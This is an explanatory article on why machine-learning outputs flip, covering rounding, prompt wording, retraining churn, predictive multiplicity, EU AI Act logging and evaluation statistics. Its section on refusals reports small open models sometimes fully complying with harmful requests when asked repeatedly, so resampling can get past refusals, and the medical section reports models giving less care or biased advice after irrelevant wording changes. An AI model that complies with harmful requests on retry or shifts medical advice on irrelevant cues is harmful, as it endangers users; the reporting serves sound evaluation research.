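The last column shows the percentage of changes from right to wrong that came from the quarter of originally correct answers with the smallest margins. If margins didn't matter, this figure would be 25%.

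| Model | Answers that changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Right-to-wrong flips from the lowest-margin quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9% | −1.8 | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.9% | −1.3 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | −0.7 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.5% | −1.3 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.7% | −1.2 | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | −0.6 | 87% |

Most of the harmful flips occurred where the original answer had only a small lead. Accuracy fell by much less than the share of answers that changed, because many edits turned a wrong answer into a right one or into a different wrong one. Larger models in both families changed fewer answers.

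The questions that flipped from right to wrong had below-average original margins, and the edits also shifted those margins unusually far. Across all questions, the edits reduced the correct answer's lead by an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 nats. On the flipped questions, the average reduction was 0.9 to 3.8 nats, depending on the model. A rounding flip, by contrast, needs a margin close to zero.

The edits were meant to preserve the meaning. Yu and colleagues left all numbers unchanged and excluded edits that would produce another French word, such as turning "d'eux" (of them) into "deux" (two). Two language models screened the questions, and human reviewers checked a sample. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B chose 300 for the original and for the lightly edited version, but chose a different answer when one more word lost its accent.

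Over all the questions, a misspelled word was more useful to every model than no word, but it can still mislead a model. On the questions whose answers had flipped, the two smaller Gemma models favored the correct answer more when the researchers deleted the misspelled words than when they left them in. However, these questions were selected because the misspelled version did badly on them, so almost any other version would tend to look better.

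Language models that compare two answers and pick the better one show a similar pattern. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested such a judge on 496 prompts with seven alternative sets of instructions. It reports that the verdict stayed the same under all seven for 33% of prompts and changed under all seven for 6%. On the judge's own preference scale, the average margin was 1.30 for the prompts whose verdict never changed and 0.65 for those whose verdict always did. Rerunning the judge with unchanged instructions also altered 43% of verdicts with a margin of zero, compared with about 5% at the two highest margins. If an experiment on wording doesn't account for this background variation, its results will include flips that would have happened anyway.

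### Patient messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) took this background variation into account in a study of medical advice. The researchers used 61 cancer cases with questions from patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed the messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, or making the tone more dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialized medical model, answered each message three times with sampling.

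Another language model then read each answer and recorded whether it advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to visit a clinician or to get a further resource such as a test. The researchers counted how often this advice differed between answers to the original and changed messages, then subtracted how often it differed between repeated answers to the original message. The table gives the remaining differences in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

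| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Further resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

An excess of 7 points can come from a modest change in each patient's advice. Suppose a model recommends home care in 10% of its answers to a message. Two answers to that message then differ 18% of the time. If typing errors raise the home-care share to 19%, answers to the original and edited messages differ 25% of the time, which is 7 points more.

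The changes also tended to make the models recommend less care. Averaged over the nine kinds of change, the models switched from advising against managing at home to advising it 4.6 percentage points more often than when they answered the original message again. For typing errors alone, the increase was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors in their advice to women than to men. In a separate test with simulated conversations, typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points.

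Extra spaces carry no information about a patient's health, but dramatic or uncertain language might, because a clinician could reasonably take a patient's distress into account. A language model wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions and made the gender changes. It may have altered medical details by accident, although the researchers checked its work by hand. The rows for spaces, capitals and typing errors are more reliable in this respect because a simple program made those edits. The study did not measure margins, so it can't show whether the affected patients were borderline cases.

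*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the style of the message changed but the medical content did not. If the clinicians' reactions are a fair guide to what is medically relevant, some of the models' changes were responses to irrelevant details.

### A date in the prompt

Software can also change a prompt without the tester noticing. Llama-3.2's template inserts the date, and when Cooper and colleagues tested past midnight, the change of date caused up to 37.6% of prompts to diverge. This could have been mistaken for hardware variation. The differences appeared between GPUs and between repeated runs on a single GPU, with both the ordinary software and the version designed to remove rounding differences, so someone who missed the date change could have concluded that the special version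 didn't work.

The date is irrelevant to the mathematics and science problems in these tests, though it can matter to some answers. Cooper and colleagues did not report the margins at which these texts diverged, so it's unclear whether the date only flipped near-ties. Their other two models have no date in their templates and were unaffected. Comparing the exact tokens in each run's input would have revealed the problem before anyone looked at the outputs.

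## Retrained models that agree on average and differ on individual cases

A rounding error or a missing accent can flip the output of an unchanged model, and replacing the model can flip it too. Developers often replace a model by running the same training program again on slightly newer data. The new model may be exactly as accurate as the old one and still reverse the answer for some people. Someone who reapplies for a loan with the same income and debts could get a different decision, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) lists among the risks of retraining.

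### One bit in one weight

Training is also a dynamical system, whose state is the network's full list of weights. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Randomness comes from the starting weights, the order of the examples, random changes to the training images (such as mirroring) and small differences between runs in the GPU's software.

Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured the effect of each source of randomness separately in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small photos into ten classes, with 100 runs for each source, varying only that source. Then they removed all randomness and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount FP32 allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

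| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test photos on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU software | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Last bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit had about the same effect as everything else combined. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the accuracies were 41.3% and 30.9% after three passes through the data, and 90.1% and 90.0% at the end of training, after 500 passes. Even when their final accuracies are this close, two such runs typically disagree on about one photo in ten.

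Any change to the weights, however small, sets off this divergence, which is why the rows are so similar. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples is therefore not enough to reproduce a network if the GPU's arithmetic still varies.

The same thing happened on ImageNet, where two runs disagreed on 20.6% of photos after a one-bit change and on 20.7% with all sources of randomness. For a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. But in networks without hidden layers, whose training error has a single lowest point, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

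### When in training a small change matters

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how the timing of a small change during training affects the resulting network. They trained a network without any randomness up to a chosen moment, made two copies, changed one slightly and finished training both on the same data in the same order. They then measured how much the error rose along a straight line between the two copies' final weights. If it doesn't rise, the copies lie in the same "valley" of low error.

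When Kwok and colleagues changed one weight at the start of training, the copies reliably ended up in different valleys. The same kind of change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to separate the copies.

This seems to conflict with an experiment in which Summers and Dinneen switched on the randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes and still found almost the full variation in accuracy. But their randomness continued until the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one change. The two groups also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues point out that networks in the same valley can still give different answers on individual examples.

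The distance between the two copies' weights didn't grow exponentially, despite the paper's title, so training resembles the weak form of sensitive dependence more than the strong, exponential one. Wider, shallower networks and a slower start to training reduced the sensitivity but didn't remove it.

### The border between settings that train and settings that fail

Training also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which determines how large each adjustment is. If the rate is too high, the error grows without limit and training fails. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the border between success and failure for a tiny network with 16 hidden neurons. He varied the learning rates of its two layers, recorded whether training succeeded for each combination, and zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification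 each time. In all six versions of the experiment, new detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude.

Sohl-Dickstein's borders have dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports similar borders for the type of network behind most language models. At a dimension of 1.98, the uncertainty exponent would be only 0.02, so specifying the learning rates more precisely would hardly help predict whether a run near the border will succeed. This matters to developers because the best settings often lie close to the border.

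The result concerns whether training works, and nobody would use the model from a failed run. It doesn't show that two successful runs with similar settings give different answers, or that a finished classifier's boundary between "cat" and "dog" is fractal. Sohl-Dickstein also expects parts of the border between successful and failed training to be smooth, for instance where the first layer learns so slowly that training reduces to a simple linear problem.

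### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Engineers use the term "churn" for disagreement between two versions of a model. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the expected percentage of cases that the two versions classify differently. A related term, "predictive multiplicity", covers all the models that a developer could reasonably have chosen. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019), a problem has predictive multiplicity if models with almost the same accuracy make conflicting predictions.

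Suppose two models each judge the same 1,000 loan applicants and are right about 900 of them. If both are wrong about the same 100 people, they agree on everyone and the churn is 0%. If they are wrong about two different groups of 100, they disagree on 200 people, and the churn is 20%. If they have k errors in common, they disagree on 200 − 2k people. The churn between two equally accurate models is therefore at most twice their error rate, or 2% for models that are right 99% of the time.

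Summers and Dinneen's networks were about 90% accurate and disagreed on 10.6% of photos, roughly half of the 20% possible if two networks never got the same photo wrong. At least 47% of the photos that one network got wrong were therefore also misclassified by the other, compared with about 10% if their errors had been unrelated. This overlap suggests that some photos are hard for nearly every run, though the result for others depends on the run.

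Churn makes it harder to tell whether a new version is better. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, anywhere from 1% to 19% of the answers may have changed. At 1% churn, every change is an improvement, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that a tester can confirm the gain by checking about ten changed answers. At 19%, only 10 of every 19 changes are improvements, and the tester has to check almost 1,000.

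### Why the disagreements gather near the boundary

Equally accurate models can disagree most on cases where the outcome is uncertain. If 100 applicants each have a 50% chance of repaying, a model that approves them all and a model that rejects them all will each be correct for 50 of them on average. If the chance is 95%, the first model will be correct for 95 on average and the second for only 5. The second model could then match the first in overall accuracy only by doing much better on other applicants.

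The size of the shift in the scores also matters, as it does for rounding. Suppose an applicant's average score across retrained models is m above the threshold, and the individual scores follow a bell curve around that average with standard deviation σ.

| Average distance above the threshold | Retrained models that approve | Chance that two of them disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| σ | 84% | 27% |
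| 2σ | 98% | 4% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Retraining can move a score much further than rounding does, so many more people are close enough to the threshold for their decision to flip. Scores can also vary more for some people than for others. An applicant with an unusual history may have a high average score across the retrained models but scores that vary a lot between them.

### Decisions close to a coin toss

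Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this for datasets about people. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each and compared the predictions for people outside the training data. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If a share p of a large number of models gives one answer, self-consistency is

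1 − 2p(1 − p),

which is 1 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

One dataset was COMPAS, a set of records on US defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was about 0.5, so models trained on different samples split almost evenly between the two predictions. For about half of the people it was below 0.7, so the models split 82 to 18 or more evenly.

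Self-consistency was much higher on a census dataset used to predict income, where most people scored above 0.9. For people below 0.75, about 40% of predictions were wrong, compared with 17% overall. This supports the idea that the models disagree mostly about people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

Resampling the data is a larger change than altering one bit, and random forests tend to vary a lot. A company that retrains a different kind of model on nearly the same data may therefore see fewer reversals. Self-consistency does not measure accuracy, because 101 models can all make the same mistake.

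Marx and colleagues looked for the worst case on another version of the COMPAS data. For each person, they searched for the most accurate simple linear model that would reverse that person's prediction. Models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best one could reverse the prediction for 44% of people, and a single such model could reverse 17%. When they instead built 1,100 models by varying ordinary training settings, the figures were 10% and 7%. The larger figures measure how many predictions a developer could have reversed by choosing a different model. Routine retraining would probably reverse fewer.

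Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found a milder problem. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform parole decisions. Using records of about 17,500 releases, Singh and Castillo built many models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The models disagreed about individuals far less often than in the theoretical worst case, which suggests that models can use very different weights and still treat most people the same.

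### Retrained language models

Few comparable measurements exist for large language models because each training run is so expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several random seeds even for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. That study used three seeds, which are the numbers that start a program's random choices.

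*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that researchers should report changes in individual predictions as well as in average scores. It gives the example of two copies of a model, fine-tuned with different seeds, that are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction in only 20% of cases. This example shows what could happen rather than a typical rate, because 20% is the lowest agreement possible when each model is wrong in 40% of cases.

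Starting from a trained model usually makes further training more stable, but Kwok and colleagues found exceptions. When they fine-tuned the language models BERT and OLMo, versions with longer initial training were sometimes more sensitive to small changes. They suspect these versions had fit their original data too closely. They measured the low-loss regions where the models ended up, so it's unclear how many answers changed.

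### Does an arbitrary decision wrong the person?

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and she learns that an equally accurate model would have approved her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses the view that such cases create a "crisis of justifiability", because applicants have reason to question whether the decisions were fair and objective.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. They consider what "arbitrary" could mean and focus on employers and lenders, who are largely free to choose their own criteria.

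- It could mean unpredictable. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may wrong an applicant, but the wrong is a broken promise.
- It could mean that no rule constrains the decision. This hardly applies to a trained model, which is itself a rule.
- It could mean unreasonable, in the sense that the model serves the lender's own aims badly. The applicant would then be claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty.

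Creel and Hellman argue that the demand for a bank to treat like cases alike is again a complaint about efficiency. They say people are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as finding borrowers who will repay. A model that accepts one of two equally reliable borrowers and rejects the other serves that purpose less well than it could. They agree that rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but it would be wrong even if race helped to predict repayment, so arbitrariness isn't what makes it wrong.

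They also give an example with 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model finds all of the qualified applicants except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. Juan can show that an equally good model would have picked him, but if the employer switched to it, Alice would have the same complaint. The existence of the second model doesn't by itself give Juan a stronger claim to the job than Alice has.

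### The same rule at every employer

Creel and Hellman argue that the harm becomes serious when many organizations use the same model. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 50% chance of passing a newly trained model and applies to ten employers. If each employer has its own model and the results are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same model, it is 1 in 2. Such applicants pass five screenings on average in both cases, but with a shared model each of them passes either all ten or none.

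Being shut out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm whatever the reason, so it needs a justification. A model that predicts well provides one, though perhaps not a sufficient one, unlike a model that relies on accidental patterns in its data. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the uniformity, even if some arbitrariness remains. They warn that several competing vendors may not be enough if they all train on the same data.

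Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that this worry is partly right. Networks trained separately on the same data disagreed on many photos, and in hiring, such disagreement would spread some of the rejections across different applicants. But the networks also shared about half of their errors or more, and applicants wrongly rejected because of shared errors would be rejected everywhere. Spreading out rejections also conflicts with the engineers' wish to reduce churn, since a new version that stays close to the old one keeps rejecting the same people.

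### Objections to the argument from scale

For some decisions, people have nowhere else to go. A rejected borrower can try another bank, but a prisoner denied parole can't apply to a different prison system. In such cases, one arbitrary prediction can do as much harm as identical rejections from a hundred employers. Public authorities also owe people more than private lenders do. Cooper, Lee and colleagues argue that predictions close to a coin toss raise serious concerns about the legitimacy of automated decisions and have implications for due process, the right to fair legal procedures. Creel and Hellman accept that arbitrariness matters where other rights require reasons for a decision, so this objection narrows their conclusion but doesn't refute it.

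Their view also allows deciding by lottery, which many people consider fair. But a deployed model differs from a lottery, even if chance determined which model the developer got, because someone on the wrong side of its boundary gets the same answer at every attempt until the developer retrains it.

Arbitrariness can also affect some groups more than others. Marx and colleagues found that the choice of model could reverse predictions of violent reoffending for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) used risk scores for rearrest and a different measure, and found conflicting predictions for 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. Which group is most affected seems to depend on the outcome and the measure. Creel and Hellman would treat such gaps as possible discrimination, which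 is wrong for reasons separate from arbitrariness. Finding the gaps requires comparing several models, not just checking one model's average error rates for each group. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed that methods for making those averages more equal can increase the number of conflicting predictions about individuals.

An arbitrary score doesn't always lead to an arbitrary decision, because a person may make the final choice. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. That share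 is high partly because a ten-point scale has nine thresholds, so many applicants are close to one.

Showing the officers the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed widely. But the officers also read essays and recommendations, and the university never used the score as a cutoff. Scores can influence decisions more elsewhere. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, although they often made exceptions for young people.

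## What can be predicted, replayed and tested in a deployed system

For an applicant, a flip can mean losing a loan. The bank running the model makes thousands of such decisions and needs to know how many would change. An auditor may have to reproduce one of them a year later, and someone choosing between two models has to decide whether a small difference in their test scores is real.

### Counting the decisions that would flip

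Suppose a bank gives 100,000 applications a score between 0 and 1 and approves those that reach 0.8. Near 0.8, the density of scores is 2 per unit, so a narrow strip of width w contains a share 2w of all applications. A software update then lowers every score by 0.001. The applications that flip are those that used to score between 0.800 and 0.801, and their number is about

100,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 200.

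If the update instead raises a random half of the scores and lowers the other half, about 100 approvals become refusals and about 100 refusals become approvals. That is still about 200 flips, but the approval rate hardly changes, so a bank that watches only this rate wouldn't notice them.

The number of flips is proportional to the density of scores at the threshold. If scores bunch there and the density is 20, the same shift changes about 2,000 decisions. Scores can bunch at the threshold when applicants know the rule and adjust their applications until they just pass.

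Coarse scores are a more extreme case. If the model gives scores only in steps of 0.01, the original density of 2 puts about 2,000 applications at exactly 0.80. A program that computes this score as 0.7999999 refuses all of them. Making the error ten times smaller doesn't help, because the score is still below the threshold.

Flips near a well-chosen threshold cost the bank little. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000, a default loses $4,000, and the score is an accurate probability of repayment. The bank then breaks even at 0.8. An applicant at 0.801 brings an expected profit of 0.801 × $1,000 − 0.199 × $4,000 = $5, so refusing someone between 0.800 and 0.801 costs the bank $2.50 on average. All 200 flips together cost it about $500. The 200 people who don't get a loan lose much more, and the bank may also have to explain why the same application got two different answers.

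Before the update, the bank can use a histogram of past scores to estimate how many decisions could flip. If no score can move by more than 0.001, only the 400 or so applications within 0.001 of the threshold, out of 100,000, could get a different decision.

### What an auditor needs to replay a decision

An auditor who wants to rerun a logged decision and get the same bits needs a record of everything that affected the arithmetic.

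| What to record | How a replay can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, including any compression | The auditor runs a slightly different model |
| Full input, as tokens | A template may have added a date or a marker |
| Software versions and settings | Another program may add in a different order or penalize repeated words |
| Type and number of chips | The sums may be split differently |
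| Number format | Each format rounds differently |
| The other requests in the batch | Their number and length can change the order of addition |
| Temperature and random seed | A sampled reply depends on the random numbers |

For an agent, the record also has to include what every tool returned, because a website or database may have changed since.

Even a careful record of settings can be incomplete. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested small open models and published a table of settings that lists software versions, GPU type, batch size and random seeds, but not the number format or which prompts shared a batch. When Larsen ran each prompt five times with greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Customers of a commercial service can record less, since usually only the provider knows the chip and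 the batch.

An auditor can often do without an exact replay if the log includes the score. Suppose the bank logged a score of 0.8004 and the replay gives 0.7998. The decision flips, but a difference this small could come from rounding. If the replay gives 0.65, something else must have changed, such as the weights or the input.

A similar check works for text generated with greedy decoding. The auditor feeds the logged reply back into the model and checks whether each token had the highest logit or nearly the highest. A single flip then affects only one position, whereas in a free rerun it could change all the text that follows. Khan and R found no divergence at a margin above 0.375 nats, so if a logged token is 3 nats below the top token, the cause is probably something other than rounding.

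### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices and systems that assess creditworthiness. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even for these systems, the article doesn't mention chips, number formats or batches, and it doesn't require anyone to reproduce an output bit for bit.

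Engineers may choose to record more than this. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to Article 12, recommends identifiers that let a developer reconstruct how a model was made. These identifiers would help an auditor find the right weights, but not the batch in which the model processed a particular application.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It isn't obvious how this applies to flips, because the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or how to measure it, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They suggest it could mean low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy. The bank's model would pass that test even if it flipped 200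 decisions, some in each direction, as long as it stayed equally accurate.

Another sentence in Article 15, which may apply more directly, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise within the system. Nolte and colleagues take this as the standard for unintentional problems, which would include rounding. They note that the Act allows some remaining risk and that some variation, such as that from random starting weights, is unavoidable. They want technical standards to specify how much variation is acceptable in each context.

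Neither article applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment delays the part of the Act that contains both articles, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as credit assessment and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

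### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one coding agent solves 31% of a set of tasks and another solves 33%, each in a single run. If repeated runs of the same agent have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of σ · √(2/n). Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. For this, d has to be about 2.8 times that standard deviation, which gives

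n ≈ 15.7 · σ²/d².

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had measured on 500 software problems.

| Real difference (points) | Runs if σ = 0.7 | Runs if σ = 1.5 | Runs if σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. At the median σ, a tester who wants to confirm the gain from 31% to 33% needs about nine runs of each agent, or 9,000 attempts in total.

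The right σ depends on the model. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how well models count objects in images, ran every model three times under each condition. The standard deviations ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. Because three runs are too few to measure one model's σ well, the researchers pooled all the results into a single σ of 0.70 and treated differences below 1.93 points as noise. By the same formula, two single runs of a model as variable as Kimi K3 would have to differ by 6.8 points to count as more than noise, so the pooled threshold is probably too low for the most variable models.

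### Variation from the choice of questions

Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show how much the score depends on those questions. Suppose two perfectly repeatable models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. With another 100 questions of the same kind, each score would typically move by about 5, so the difference of 2 means little. This is an example from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, who separates the two sources of variation:

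total variance = variance from the questions + variance from the answers.

Running the same questions more times reduces only the variance from the model's answers. A tester can reduce the variance from the choice of questions by adding more questions or by comparing models question by question. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation.

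Wang calculated the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, with models that solve about half of them. Without pairing or repeated runs, two scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, the answers typically contributed more variance than the questions once the comparison was paired, so repeated runs are often worthwhile.

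Wang also gives a rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one answer per question. If the models get a share p of N questions right, the standard error of the difference is about √(p(1 − p)/N). Many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, but at p = 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires about 780 questions for a gap of 5 points, 4,900 for 2 points and 19,600 for 1 point.

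Published error bars can also be too small. Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten separate questions, because a model that fails one version will probably fail others. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, cites a finding that error bars can more than triple when the calculation accounts for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

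The second of these papers also compares a model with itself as a safeguard. If a method finds a "difference" between two samples from the same model, it is measuring noise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each question is.

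### Refusals of harmful requests

Safety tests often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. To test how reliable this is, Larsen sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that got more than one label.

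| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. So the judge alone caused at least nine of the model's 81 flips at that temperature. Other changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

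The flips were concentrated in requests where it's less clear what the model should do. For 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request when a test covers several temperatures, which brought agreement with the majority label of all 20 responses to about 95%.

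But the majority label can hide rare failures. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the majority label is "refusal", but someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Three refusals in a row are weak evidence of a low compliance rate, since a model that complies 60% of the time would produce them in 6% of tests. To show with 95% confidence that the compliance rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent trials that all end in refusal. Larsen found at least one full compliance for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. In half of these, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average to get full compliance.

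### Chatbots that answer differently on different days

People who ask chatbots for information can see the same variation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. To count as consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded.

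Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Recurring problems included outdated information and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

A wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday could have several causes, and asking once a day can't separate them.

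| Possible cause | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ask many times within a few minutes |
| Web search | Turn search off, or give the model the same saved pages |
| A new version of the model | Request a fixed version |
| A changed date or hidden instruction | Compare the full prompts |
| Rounding | Hold everything above constant, use greedy decoding and ask again |

Sampling alone could easily produce the pattern in the title. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly 80% of the time, independently each day. The chance that it is wrong on a given Sunday and right the next day is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The chance that this happens at least once in ten weeks is 83%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

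Web search clearly changed some answers in an earlier trial. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and again afterwards. Some then corrected themselves and cited the new articles. For instance, Grok first said an AI-generated image of burning ambulances showed a real scene, but later used Full Fact's article to debunk it. Others repeated their errors. Grok also corrected one mistake about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

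Updates could also have contributed, because Full Fact didn't specify an exact version of ChatGPT or Grok. OpenAI and Google objected that the trial used developer access, which differs from what most people see. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims.

Rounding probably explains little of the variation in chatbots that sample their answers, because sampling usually makes the texts differ before a rounding error does. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, two runs of Qwen3-32B typically first differed at token 9 with sampling and at token 32 without it.

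### Limits on what anyone can predict

Better records and more tests reduce uncertainty, but some researchers have asked whether chaos limits prediction however intelligent the predictor is. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how fast a small error grows as a ball bounces between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about 5. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes about 2 centimeters, as large as the disks.

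According to the horizon formula, measuring the starting position five times as precisely extends the forecast by only one bounce. Quantum mechanics limits how precise that measurement can be, so any forecast fails after a certain number of bounces. The research group AI Impacts, where Heninger did this work, concludes more generally in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even an arbitrarily intelligent system can't know some important things about the future.

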